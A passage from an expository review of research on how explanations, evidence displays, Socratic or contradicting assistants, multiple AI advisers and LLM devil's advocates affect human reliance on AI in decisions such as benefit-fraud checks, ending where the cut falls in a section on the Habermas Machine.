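Without any support, people believed the wrong answers more often than the right ones, because the chosen questions had tempting wrong answers. An explanation increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, lowering the signal detection threshold for accepting an answer from about −0.61 to −0.86. Sources barely changed the threshold (−0.55) but raised sensitivity, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, from about −0.33 to 0.15, which is from worse than chance to slightly better.

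Explanations also discouraged further questions. After a wrong answer with no support, 65.3% of people said they would be likely to ask a follow-up question, compared with 27.6% after a wrong answer with an explanation. Training may make this worse. Kim and colleagues note that people prefer longer and more detailed answers, so a model trained on human ratings will tend to supply details whether or not they are true.

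A flawed explanation can reveal an error. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with the answers that had self-contradictory explanations 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions arose by accident on particular questions, so differences between the questions may explain some of the gap.

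A more recent experiment reached a similar result on a task where people had more relevant knowledge. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 2026) asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable. The AI's advice was right on 75% of the listings. Written explanations raised people's acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that chance could easily produce.

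Explanations still made people more accurate overall, by about three percentage points, because most of the advice they accepted was right. On these figures, explanations would have reduced accuracy only if the AI had been wrong more than about two times in three. But people became no better at recognising its errors. Every group scored between 62% and 67%, below the AI's 75%, so people would have done better on these listings by accepting all of its advice.

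Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants two partial verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the car's specifications. This raised acceptance of right advice from 69.8% to 74.7% but reduced corrections of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. The display changed people's behaviour only when the two verdicts agreed. The researchers had selected the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. Outside the laboratory, agreement often suggests a better answer, so relying on it was understandable.

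### When checking costs less than solving

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues treat overreliance as partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against what they expect to gain. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only when checking it takes less effort than solving the task unaided. A route drawn through a maze meets this condition, because checking whether a line crosses a wall is much quicker than finding a way through. Explanations reduced overreliance in their maze experiments.

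The trade-off can be written as an inequality. Let q be the chance that the program is wrong, L the cost of acting on a wrong answer, s the effort of working the case out alone and v the effort of checking the explanation, all measured in minutes of work. Accepting the answer without looking has an expected cost of qL. An explanation will move a person from accepting the answer in this way to checking it only if

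v < qL < s

Suppose a caseworker needs ten minutes to read a file and thinks a false accusation is as bad as an hour of extra work. If the program is wrong on one file in 20, the expected harm from accepting its mark equals three minutes of work, so she won't spend ten minutes reading. If the explanation points to one deposit that she can check in a minute, she will check it. But if the program improves until it is wrong on only one file in 100, the expected harm falls to 0.6 minutes, and even the one-minute check is no longer worthwhile. This assumes that checking always reveals an error if there is one. It also uses her own estimate of the harm, and the claimant who might lose his home would put it higher.

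*Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) calls a task verifiable when an explanation can prove the answer, as a route does for a maze or worked steps do for a sum. Highlighted words in a hotel review can support the conclusion that it is fake, but can't prove it. A caseworker can check a program's output that "the March deposits exceed the declared income", but if the output is "this claim resembles past frauds", she must either read the whole file or trust the program.

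Links to sources let people verify an answer, but checking may take more time or effort than they are willing to spend. In the experiment with Theta, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. On questions where people opened one, they took about twice as long, 2.11 minutes against 1.08. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source got 37.0% right, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful and would have done better anyway.

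Putting the documents inside the interface seems to reduce the effort of checking them. Greta Warren and colleagues did this in a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), where about two thirds of participants opened every document and nearly all opened at least one for each claim. Participants judged the AI's output successfully whichever type of explanation they saw, which suggests that access to the evidence mattered more than the style of explanation. The fact-checking task may also have prompted people to look, so the placement of the documents probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

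Experts can benefit from very simple pointers. For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) spent 18 months following a team in Norway that had built a model to estimate an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The developers expected clinicians to want an account of the model's inner workings, but the clinicians wanted to see what the model had detected so that they could compare it with their own assessment. The team gave them a graph of the estimated risk in each five-second stretch of the video, and the clinicians replayed the stretches with high scores.

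Clinicians could still disagree with the model when they had the graph. For one infant, the model put the risk at 76% and the clinicians thought it was low. One of them asked herself what she had missed, watched the video again and did a further assessment of the infant's movements. They kept their conclusion but decided to monitor the child more closely. The clinicians always saw the model's estimate after making their own decision, so they had a judgement to compare it with. The study included only nine infants, so it is better evidence of what clinicians find usable than of whether they catch more errors.

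### Evidence without a recommendation

Even an explanation that is easy to check starts from the machine's answer, so the caseworker has to decide whether the program is right about the claim as well as whether the claim is fraudulent. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller argued that systems should stop recommending an answer and defending it. His alternative, evaluative AI, is a form of hypothesis-driven support that shows the evidence for and against each option without recommending one.

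Miller drew on research showing that people make sense of a situation by forming a tentative explanation, looking for evidence for and against it, and revising it. In his example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions rules out unlikely conditions and presents several plausible ones, such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma. The doctor chooses which to explore, and the tool supplies the evidence for and against them. Miller intended the method for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, because it takes more effort than reading a recommendation.

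One way to measure evidence for such a display is its weight, which compares how likely the evidence is if a hypothesis is true with how likely it is if the hypothesis is false:

weight = ln[P(evidence | hypothesis) / P(evidence | not the hypothesis)]

A positive weight favours the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. For a housing benefit claim, a display might contain these items, with invented frequencies:

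| Evidence in the file | Share of fraudulent claims with it | Share of honest claims with it | Weight for fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cash deposit | 30% | 10% | +1.10 |
| Irregular working hours | 50% | 40% | +0.22 |
| Payslips match the declared hours | 20% | 80% | −1.39 |

The weights add up to −0.07, so the evidence almost cancels out. By Bayes' rule, adding this total to the logarithm of the starting odds gives the logarithm of the new odds. If one claim of this kind is fraudulent for every five that are honest, the starting log odds are ln 0.2, or −1.61. The new log odds are −1.68, which corresponds to a 16% chance of fraud, down slightly from 17% before considering the evidence.

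A hypothesis-driven display would show the caseworker each item of evidence and leave the conclusion to her. She might know that the deposit came from the sale of a car and set that item aside, which would lower the chance of fraud to about 6%. She could not make that correction if she saw only a "suspicious" mark. The weights can be added only if the items are independent among fraudulent claims and among honest ones. Otherwise the total counts the overlap twice.

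When there are more than two possibilities, each needs its own list of evidence. *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that does this for seven skin diagnoses. The user uploads an image and selects a diagnosis, and the tool marks features of the image with their weights for and against that diagnosis. It also shows other images with the same feature. The researchers built the weight calculation into three image-recognition networks and compared their F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms, with those of the original networks. The scores stayed within about 1.4 points of the originals when features were identified only by number, and were about one to four points lower when features had names such as "regular pigmentation". The named version may still serve doctors better, because they would struggle to dispute a feature identified only by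 number.

### What happens when the recommendation disappears

In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked 375 people to estimate the chance that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. Participants saw 20 facts about each stranger, such as age and education, and could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. One group worked alone, and three others received a recommendation, evidence for and against, or both. A fifth group received no recommendation but could open the evidence with two buttons. Kornowicz scored each estimate by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the truth, so lower scores are better and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

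In Benk and Miller's experiment, 290 people worked on word puzzles, judging whether a proposed theme connected some of 16 words. The simulated AI was right 70% of the time. One group saw its recommendation. A second saw the recommendation and an explanation with signs of the AI's uncertainty. A third saw the recommendation and could explore alternatives, while a fourth had only the evidence to explore.

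The third trial was closer to legal work. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, anyone who reports an illegal post to a platform has to say why it is illegal. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) gave 450 people in Germany a mock feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal, and asked them to choose the right provision of German criminal law. One group worked without AI, one saw a suggested provision with a reason, and one saw arguments for and against several provisions. Both AI groups received good help on one illegal post and misleading help on the other.

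| Trial and measure | No AI | Recommendation | Recommendation with reasons | Evidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kornowicz: average error score | 0.200 | 0.173 | 0.201 | 0.185 (0.230 on request) |
| Kornowicz: seconds per estimate | 41.3 | 41.2 | 57.2 | 56.4 (51.7 on request) |
| Benk and Miller: shift in evidence threshold | 0 | −0.19 | −0.34 | −0.09 |
| Benk and Miller: seconds per puzzle | – | 28.9 | – | 48.5 |
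| Sekwenz and colleagues: right when the AI was right | – | – | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Sekwenz and colleagues: right when the AI was wrong | – | – | 46.0% | 74.0% |

The differences in Kornowicz's error scores were not statistically significant. His model could add little, since it scored 0.178 on its own, only slightly better than unaided people, and with four estimates per person, chance could have a large effect on the scores. People also made limited use of the evidence. Of those who had to open it, 62.6% did so in every round.

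When Kornowicz asked people how they had reached their estimates, those without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 of the strangers' characteristics, while those who could open the evidence mentioned 1.6. The second group may simply have described the display instead of listing the facts. But they may also have let the list of evidence replace some of their own reasoning, even though it contained no verdict.

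Kornowicz contrasts his result with an earlier 2024 trial by Le and colleagues, in which people sorted houses into three price bands using six facts about each. In that trial, evidence without a recommendation improved decisions and took no extra time. The evidence was visible from the start, and each person made 12 decisions, compared with four in Kornowicz's study.

Benk and Miller found the lower evidence threshold, with no change in accuracy, in all three groups that saw a recommendation. Letting people explore alternatives gave little protection, since the threshold still fell by 0.21. In the groups that saw a recommendation alone or with an explanation, the threshold also fell further from the first ten puzzles, where people got feedback, to the last ten, where they didn't.

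People who had only the evidence stayed close to the unaided threshold, but this result is uncertain. Their shift was −0.09 with a standard error of 0.06, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.21 to 0.03, a range that includes the shift from a bare recommendation. The usual threshold was also high, at about 1.16, so people were rejecting many genuine themes, and a somewhat lower threshold may have done no harm. The same shift would matter more in an office that accuses people of fraud.

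Participants took 68% longer with evidence alone than with a bare recommendation. Benk and Miller also report that knowing more about the task improved people's sensitivity but did not change their thresholds, and conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. But the participants were members of the public with varying knowledge, so the experiment provides little evidence about professionals.

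Sekwenz and colleagues found the clearest benefit. When the help was misleading, people who saw arguments on each side were right 28 percentage points more often than those who saw a suggestion with a reason, even though the researchers had given the wrong provision the strongest supporting arguments. The advantage was greatest when the wrong provision was legally close to the right one, the kind of error people find hardest to spot. When the help was good, the group that saw both sides did 4.7 points worse, but the difference was not significant.

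If the AI were right more than about 86% of the time and people behaved the same way, the suggestion with a reason would produce more right answers overall. Decisions also took longer with evidence. The median was 236 seconds for people who had good help, compared with 204 seconds for people who saw a suggestion.

Choosing the right provision didn't make people better at defending their choice. Two trained assessors rated the reasons participants wrote and found no reliable difference between either AI group and people working alone. Sekwenz and colleagues suggest that the display helps people revise a choice but doesn't help them build an argument. For a caseworker who wants to record a dissent that her manager will take seriously, building an argument may matter as much as revising a choice.

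The trials may disagree because they differed in how easily people could check the evidence. A participant in the legal experiment could compare each argument with the post on the screen. In the income experiment, the display showed people how strongly a stranger's age or education counted for or against a high income, which they had no way to verify. If so, removing the verdict helps more when people can judge the evidence that replaces it. The trials differ in many other ways, so this remains a conjecture until a single experiment varies how easily the evidence can be checked.

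### Explanations for the opposite answer

Another approach keeps the recommendation and adds an argument against it. Reingold and colleagues call this a dissenting explanation, which explains why a second program reached the opposite answer. They tested it with 178 people, who judged whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine. Two programs disagreed on all 20 reviews. The main program is right on about 87% of reviews in general but was right on only 12 of these.

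One group of participants saw only the main program's answer, and a second group also saw the words that had influenced it. A third group saw all of this plus the second program's dissenting answer and its highlighted words. A fourth saw the main program's answer with words for and against it, all taken from that program. The third group agreed with the main program's errors less than the second and fourth groups did. Evidence against an answer therefore seems to influence people more when it comes with a rival answer.

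Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. The program gave 12 right answers and eight wrong ones, so accuracy would stay level if agreement with the right answers fell two points for every three-point fall in agreement with the wrong ones. People who saw the dissent also reported the least trust in the program, so they may mostly have become more doubtful of everything it said. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier research in which a disagreeing second opinion reduced reliance on the first, whether or not the first was right.

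Ordinarily trained programs rarely disagree, and the two in this experiment did so on only 10% of reviews. To produce a dissent on demand, Reingold and colleagues retrained a program on a single review until it changed its answer. This worked for roughly 80% of reviews and left the program's general accuracy at about 88%. The result is a useful warning that an equally accurate program could have given the opposite answer in so many cases. But the method also produces objections to correct answers. If every "suspicious" mark came with an objection, caseworkers would learn nothing from the presence of one and might stop reading them.

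### Evidence that people can dispute

A list of weights has no place for an objection to one of its items. If the caseworker knows that the deposit came from a car sale, that affects what the deposit means, but she can only ignore the item or accept its weight. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes building hypothesis-driven displays on computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents a dispute as a network of claims, with links showing which claims support or attack which others.

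Every claim starts with a weight between 0 and 1, and each link between claims has a weight for its influence. A formula then calculates each claim's final strength from its starting weight and the strengths of the claims that support or attack it. In the paper's medical example, symptoms support or attack diagnoses, which in turn support or attack treatments. If every claim starts at 0.5, antiviral drugs and antibiotics both end with a strength of 0.40, and a bronchodilator, which opens the airways, ends with 0.31.

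In the benefit office, the caseworker could add "the money came from selling a car" as an attack on the deposit. That would weaken the deposit as evidence, and so weaken the case for fraud. Her objection would stay in the network, where a colleague could see it and attack it, for example by pointing out that the claimant never owned a car. Yin and colleagues also want a formula that never lowers a hypothesis's rank when support for it is added, and that ranks two hypotheses equally when their evidence is identical. Several existing formulas satisfy these rules, but it isn't clear that any of them keeps the ranking stable when the weights change slightly.

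The weights in the benefit table come from frequencies that an office could measure in its past files, but nobody can simply count how strongly a car sale attacks a cash deposit. Someone would have to set that value, and a small change to it might change how the hypotheses rank.

Yin and colleagues present the ranking as a record of the system's preferences and leave the decision to the user. They haven't tested it with users, who may take a list with "fraud" at the top as a recommendation. Benk and Miller's participants lowered their thresholds after seeing a recommendation, even when they could explore the alternatives. An office could avoid this by showing the network without the ranking, but caseworkers would then have to weigh a complicated set of claims on their own.

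## Assistants that ask questions or argue the other side

A display of evidence shows only what someone thought to include. A conversational assistant could ask the caseworker what else might explain the cash deposit, or argue that the claim is honest after she has decided it is fraudulent. Several assistants could give her separate opinions, and an assistant could take part in a meeting where she is the only person who disagrees. Designers hope that questions and objections will make people think harder, but people can also give in to an objection, or ignore it, without much thought.

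### Questions in place of answers

Chatbots often ask clarifying questions, such as which year a claim covers, to find out what the user wants. A Socratic assistant asks about the user's reasoning. If the caseworker writes that the deposit proves fraud, it might ask how an honest claimant could have received the money. *Is That Clear?* (2026) separates the two kinds of question and cites evidence that questions about reasoning can help people spot flawed claims.

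The prototype chatbot in *Critical Inker* (2026) breaks a piece of writing into claims and the reasons offered for them, then asks about particular logical links. Its map of an argument overlapped 91.2% with maps drawn by people, and it correctly judged whether an argument was valid 87% of the time, so a writer would sometimes have to defend a sound step. In early feedback, one user liked being left to think, but the chatbot also asked about points that users felt they had already covered. The prototype hasn't yet been tested to see whether people reason better with it.

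An assistant that only asks questions also refuses to write the answer, and that refusal alone might make people think. A comparison with an ordinary chatbot therefore couldn't show whether the questions themselves had an effect. The randomised trial in *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) gives both groups of students a chatbot that won't write any of their essay. One chatbot follows a general tutoring prompt, while the other analyses the student's argument, picks critical questions to suit it and reviews each revision. A difference between the groups would then come from the structured questioning.

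*Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026) describes a pilot of a Socratic assistant in a university course on research methods and statistics. Students showed no gain on a standard test of critical thinking. The pilot could have missed a narrow improvement, because it lasted only one semester and such tests exclude course content by design. But students most often used the assistant to confirm what they already thought, which a sycophantic model would make easy even if it were instructed to ask questions.

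### Assistants that contradict the user

*Cognitive Dissonance Artificial Intelligence (CD-AI)* (Deliu, 2025) proposes an assistant that people would find harder to use to confirm what they already believe. If a user asked whether AI should have legal personhood, it would give the strongest case on each side and decline to choose. It would then ask which argument most challenged the user's beliefs and what evidence would change their mind, and leave them to write their own conclusion. If the user seemed frustrated, it would offer help and simpler contradictions.

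This is a proposal without data, and Deliu acknowledges that it could paralyse or manipulate people. The proposal also assumes that both sides have equally good support. A claimant who asks whether he has one month or three to appeal needs the right answer, and a strong case for the wrong one could lead him to miss the deadline. The design draws on the theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding contradictory beliefs. Deliu notes that people may relieve this discomfort by changing their minds, but also by justifying what they already think or looking for support for it.

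Counterarguments can also simply persuade people. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), people judged trolley dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several, and then read a language model's case against their judgement. Some reversed their judgement, more often when they had been unsure or had found the dilemma difficult. Older people with lower cognitive functioning were particularly susceptible. Because the dilemmas have no agreed answer, a reversal could mean that someone had reconsidered or had given in.

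When a right answer exists, we can work out when automatic contradiction helps. Suppose an assistant always argues against the caseworker's first conclusion. Let p be the chance that she is right, a the chance that the assistant talks her out of a right answer and b the chance that it talks her out of a wrong one. She gains (1 − p)b and loses pa, so her accuracy improves only if

b/a > p/(1 − p)

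If a person is right 70% of the time, objections must change their mind at least 2.33 times as often when they are wrong as when they are right, or their accuracy will fall. If they are right 90% of the time, objections must do so at least nine times as often. Objecting to every decision therefore suits hard cases and people who are often wrong. It harms people who are usually right unless the case against a true conclusion is noticeably weaker than the case against a false one, and a fluent language model can make a weak case look strong.

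Two programs could instead argue against each other while the person listens. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared this arrangement with a single adviser, using claims about Covid-19 and the climate. When language models were the judges, a single adviser improved their accuracy if it argued for the truth and reduced it sharply if it argued for a falsehood. With two debaters, accuracy varied less, but the largest gains disappeared. One of the judges, GPT-4o, was also affected by whether the correct debater spoke first. Human judges may react differently, but an office that used debates would be wise to vary the order.

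### When several AI advisers agree

People can now put the same question to several AI systems and compare the answers. If the systems agree, a person may go along with them because they think the shared answer is probably right (informational conformity) or to avoid the social cost of disagreeing (normative conformity). In Solomon Asch's experiment, people who heard everyone around them give the same wrong answer to an easy visual question went along with it in 37% of trials on average. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) cites one version with robots in which people didn't conform significantly and another in which they did.

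Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AI systems. Each person made 50 predictions of one kind: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed-dater would want to see a partner again. Participants answered first, read the advisers' predictions and reasons one at a time, and then gave a final answer. Every adviser was right on 35 of the 50 cases.

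Three advisers were better than one on two of the tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task. Five advisers gave no further benefit.

The advisers sometimes disagreed because they were different statistical models. The table shows how often people in the five-adviser groups switched to the majority's answer when it contradicted their own. The last column shows the calculated rate at which the majority would be right in those cases if the advisers' errors were independent.

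| Advisers' opinions | Income | Reoffending | Dating | Majority right, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five agreed | 88% | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Four against one | 74% | 38% | 42% | 88% |
| Three against two | 30% | 21% | 28% | 57% |

A single dissenting adviser significantly reduced switching on the reoffending and dating tasks, but the drop on the income task was not significant. Confidence rose after unanimous advice, stayed about the same after a four-to-one split, and fell on two of the three tasks after a three-to-two split.

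The last column is calculated from the odds that one adviser is right, which are 7 to 3. If both answers are equally likely at first, each independent adviser multiplies the odds of its answer by 7/3, and advisers on opposite sides cancel out. The odds for the majority's answer are therefore (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, when all five advisers agree; (7/3)³, or about 13 to 1, when they split four to one; and 7 to 3 when they split three to two. These odds are then divided by 0.64/0.36, because the participant's own first answer, which is right 64% of the time, counts against the majority.

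By that standard, people were far too ready to abandon a four-to-one majority. But the advisers were not independent. Tsuchiya and Baba drew them from a single family of models built from the same 500 cases, so they probably shared many errors. Five copies of one program would always agree, and their agreement would be no stronger evidence than one copy's answer. The caseworker can't tell from her screen whether her advisers are independent. Tsuchiya and Baba warn that this makes it easy to produce an artificial majority.

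The dissent made people more reluctant to follow the majority, but hardly better at judging when it was right. In the income task, when all three advisers agreed on an answer that contradicted a person's own, people accepted the advice 90% of the time if it was right and 79% of the time if it was wrong. When one adviser disagreed with the other two, the rates fell to 46% and 40%. In signal detection terms, the threshold for accepting the majority's answer rose from about −1.04 to 0.18, while sensitivity fell from about 0.48 to 0.15. The threshold also rose in the other two tasks, where sensitivity was close to zero throughout. These figures are rough because they are based on averages of individual rates.

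People's accuracy still rose after they saw the advice when the advisers split four to one, but not when they split three to two. Tsuchiya and Baba think the near-even split confused people. They also gave 88 more people advisers with human faces, names and a chatty tone, which made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance. Participants reported little pressure from the advisers, with average ratings below 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. This suggests they took agreement among the advisers mainly as evidence, although some wrote that they had felt obliged to go along.

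### Real and assigned dissent

A dissenting program among several AI advisers is still a fairly weak kind of opposition, since nobody has to face it in person. Groups have long tried to create opposition by appointing a devil's advocate, who argues against the prevailing view regardless of their own beliefs. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth has spent years comparing such advocates with people who really disagree, and describes two of the experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

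In the first, four people sat at a partitioned table and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation, and all initially favoured less than $150,000. The messages each participant saw from the other three were scripted, and two of the three always agreed with her. In one version the third agreed as well. In the other versions the third made identical arguments for high compensation, either from conviction or because the experimenter had asked them to play devil's advocate.

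Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a real dissenter produced the most ideas of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts in defence of their original position.

The second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether a more convincing advocate would work better. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds and then proposed solutions. Some groups faced a real dissenter. Others faced an advocate who was assigned a position to argue and whose own view was unknown, opposed to that position or the same as it. Groups with a real dissenter proposed more solutions, and more creative ones, than groups with any of the three kinds of advocate, even when the group knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position.

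Nemeth argues that people engage differently with someone who is playing a part because that person can't be persuaded to change position. Real disagreement makes people consider that they may be wrong. The experiments measured the range and originality of people's thinking, not whether they reached correct decisions. In related work on information-seeking, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) also found that real differences of opinion did more than devil's advocacy to stop groups from looking only for evidence that supported their views.

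These comparisons show that assigned dissent is worse than real dissent, but not that it is useless. A group in which everyone agrees may have no real dissenter. A language model told to object seems to be in the same position as Nemeth's advocate, because everybody knows it has instructions to disagree and nobody can persuade it.

### A devil's advocate for the group or for the AI

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, were more optimistic. They suggested that a language model could present opposing views without putting any group member at social risk. They tested this with 350 people in 120 groups of two or three, using GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models.

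Each group judged whether eight defendants would reoffend within two years. Members first made their own predictions, then saw a recommendation from a program called RiskComp and discussed the case in a chat. They then made final predictions, and the majority prediction became the group's decision. Chiang and colleagues had deliberately trained RiskComp on records that left out all Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier adult offences. On the cases used in the experiment, RiskComp was right 37.5% of the time for those defendants and 62.5% of the time for others.

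The devil's advocate came in four versions. It challenged either the group's initial majority or RiskComp's recommendation, and it either posted three short criticisms at the start or took part throughout. The interactive versions checked each message and replied only if it contained an argument for the position they were meant to oppose. Their replies questioned the reasoning in a sentence or two.

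Only the interactive advocate that challenged RiskComp significantly raised accuracy, by 0.135 standard deviations over groups with no advocate. That would be a gain of about 6.6 percentage points if groups were right about 60% of the time. Neither version that challenged the majority made a significant difference.

The evidence for the winning design is weak. Its p-value was 0.047, and with four versions tested, the chance that at least one would reach that level by luck is almost one in five. The gain came mainly from familiar kinds of case, and people didn't follow RiskComp's wrong recommendations significantly less often. The advocate didn't reliably protect the Black defendants whom RiskComp had been built to misjudge. It received only RiskComp's prediction and no information about the gap in RiskComp's training data.

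Still, challenging the machine might plausibly work better, because people can question a program's recommendation without anybody losing face, whereas an attack on the majority's view is an attack on its members' own judgement. When the interactive version challenged RiskComp, discussions were about 198 words longer than in groups without an advocate. They were shorter than this when it challenged the majority.

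The most accurate groups also thought they had done worst. They rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.82 out of 5, compared with 4.41 in groups without an advocate. Some participants mocked the program or ignored it when it repeated itself.

### A junior and three seniors

Everyone in Chiang and colleagues' groups had equal standing. A trainee who disagrees with three managers has more to lose. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposed, but did not test, a program that could voice the trainee's objection as its own. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) then tested it on 96 people in South Korea, in 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior".

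The researchers assigned the roles at random. They told seniors that they were responsible for the company's stability, and juniors that they had to prove their worth with bold decisions. Each group chose whom to promote in one 20-minute chat and which contractor to hire in another. Each choice had a safe option, a risky but promising one, and a middling one. Seniors could award the junior a bonus, so juniors seemed to risk losing money by disagreeing with them, although everyone received the same pay in the end.

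Every group held one discussion without AI and one with a program based on GPT-4o. In half of the groups, the program posted its own counterarguments, in four steps:

1. It waited until the group had exchanged eight messages.
2. It summarised the view that was winning.
3. It acknowledged that view and raised a gentle objection, usually as a question.
4. It compared the objection with its earlier ones, to avoid repeating itself.

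In the other groups, the junior could also send the program a private message, which it rephrased and posted as its own opinion. The program also kept producing its own objections so that nobody could tell which ones came from the junior. Seniors knew that an AI was taking part but not that it could relay messages.

The table gives the juniors' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, and how much they typed.

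| | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to speak up | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

When the program made its own counterarguments, juniors felt less marginalised and were more satisfied with both the discussion and its result. One said she no longer felt like the only person who stood out. The juniors' sense of safety didn't improve. The seniors' ratings changed little in any version.

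When the AI relayed their messages, juniors typed about 23% more than without AI, though this increase was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and they did not send more messages. They felt less safe, less influential and less satisfied. Several had hoped the AI would get the seniors to consider their view, but the seniors passed over it. Juniors also had to follow the discussion while writing private messages, then wait for the AI's next turn.

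Only 12 juniors used each version of the program, so one or two unhappy people could noticeably move an average. The earlier *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reported that counterarguments raised satisfaction among 48 people in 12 groups. But both papers report the same safety score for juniors with the AI, 4.08 with a standard deviation of 2.15, so the later paper probably includes the same groups and the earlier one can't be counted as separate confirmation.

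### Cover, substitute or noise

Machine dissent might make it easier for a human dissenter to speak up. In Behavioral Scientist's interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, and that one challenger frees other people to disagree even if the challenger is wrong. The juniors' reports fit this, as does a senior's remark that the junior seemed readier to speak once somebody was on their side. But this support didn't change many decisions, as groups in Lee and colleagues' experiment chose the seniors' preferred option about 80% of the time. Neither task had a right answer, so this doesn't show that the groups decided badly.

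When the program relays a junior's message, it hides her identity, but it also presents her objection in its own words and under its own name. If the objection changes the decision, she gets no credit, and if it fails, she can't defend it without revealing herself. One junior complained that the program had made an idea sound too formal, and another wondered who would be responsible if the AI's words changed the result. Lee and colleagues suggest letting the sender edit the wording and choose when to post it. That might reduce the frustration, but a message under the AI's name would still give her no standing in the argument.

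A junior's dissent would still be easy to dismiss if an AI voiced it. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. Seniors also noticed that the program's stance shifted as the group's view changed, so it seemed to be objecting for the sake of it. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found the same reluctance in another setting. People were about 0.46 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to adopt an expression from a partner they believed was an AI, and more willing to adopt one that was close to the group's norm. A junior's dissent is by nature far from the norm, so people would have two reasons to reject it when it came from an AI.

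Groups do take some of a machine's contributions into account. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) gave each member of 81 teams different facts about a problem, and the best option was clear only when they combined them. Teams whose AI had all the facts made better decisions than teams without AI. When the AI had only some of the facts, people mistrusted it, and their teams did no better than those without AI. A program that can show the managers a payslip they have overlooked may therefore influence them more than one that asks whether they have considered the alternatives.

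Lee and colleagues recommend, but haven't tested, requiring a group to answer each objection before it votes. In the benefit office, three managers about to stop a claim would have to write down why the deposit couldn't have come from a car sale. They could still write a perfunctory answer, but the trainee could then reply to it in her own name. Nobody has compared such a program with the obvious alternative, a second trainee who shares her doubts.

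## Machine support for public deliberation

Suppose a council needs a new rule for allocating its empty flats, and 2,000 residents write in. About 60% want to put families in the worst housing first, and 40% want to put those who have waited longest first. Officials can't hold a discussion among 2,000 people, so somebody has to condense the replies, and a language model can do that in seconds. How the 40% fare depends on what the model's designers count as a good result, which might be the text that residents approve of most, the points that people on opposite sides both accept, or the fullest record of what everyone said.

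### How the Habermas Machine works

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine looks for the text that a group will approve of most. It takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of five. A discussion of one question takes about 15 minutes:

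1. Each member privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a set of possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A reward model uses each member's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The program combines the predicted rankings, as in a ranked-choice election, to pick the drafts that members see. The members then rank these themselves.
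5. Each member privately criticises the winning statement. The program writes new drafts that take account of the criticism, and the members rank those.

The method of combining the rankings matters a great deal to a minority. Suppose that three members of a group want to put need first and two want to put waiting time first, and that the reward model predicts these ratings, from 1 to 7, for three drafts:

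| Draft | Each of the three | Each of the two | Average | Lowest |
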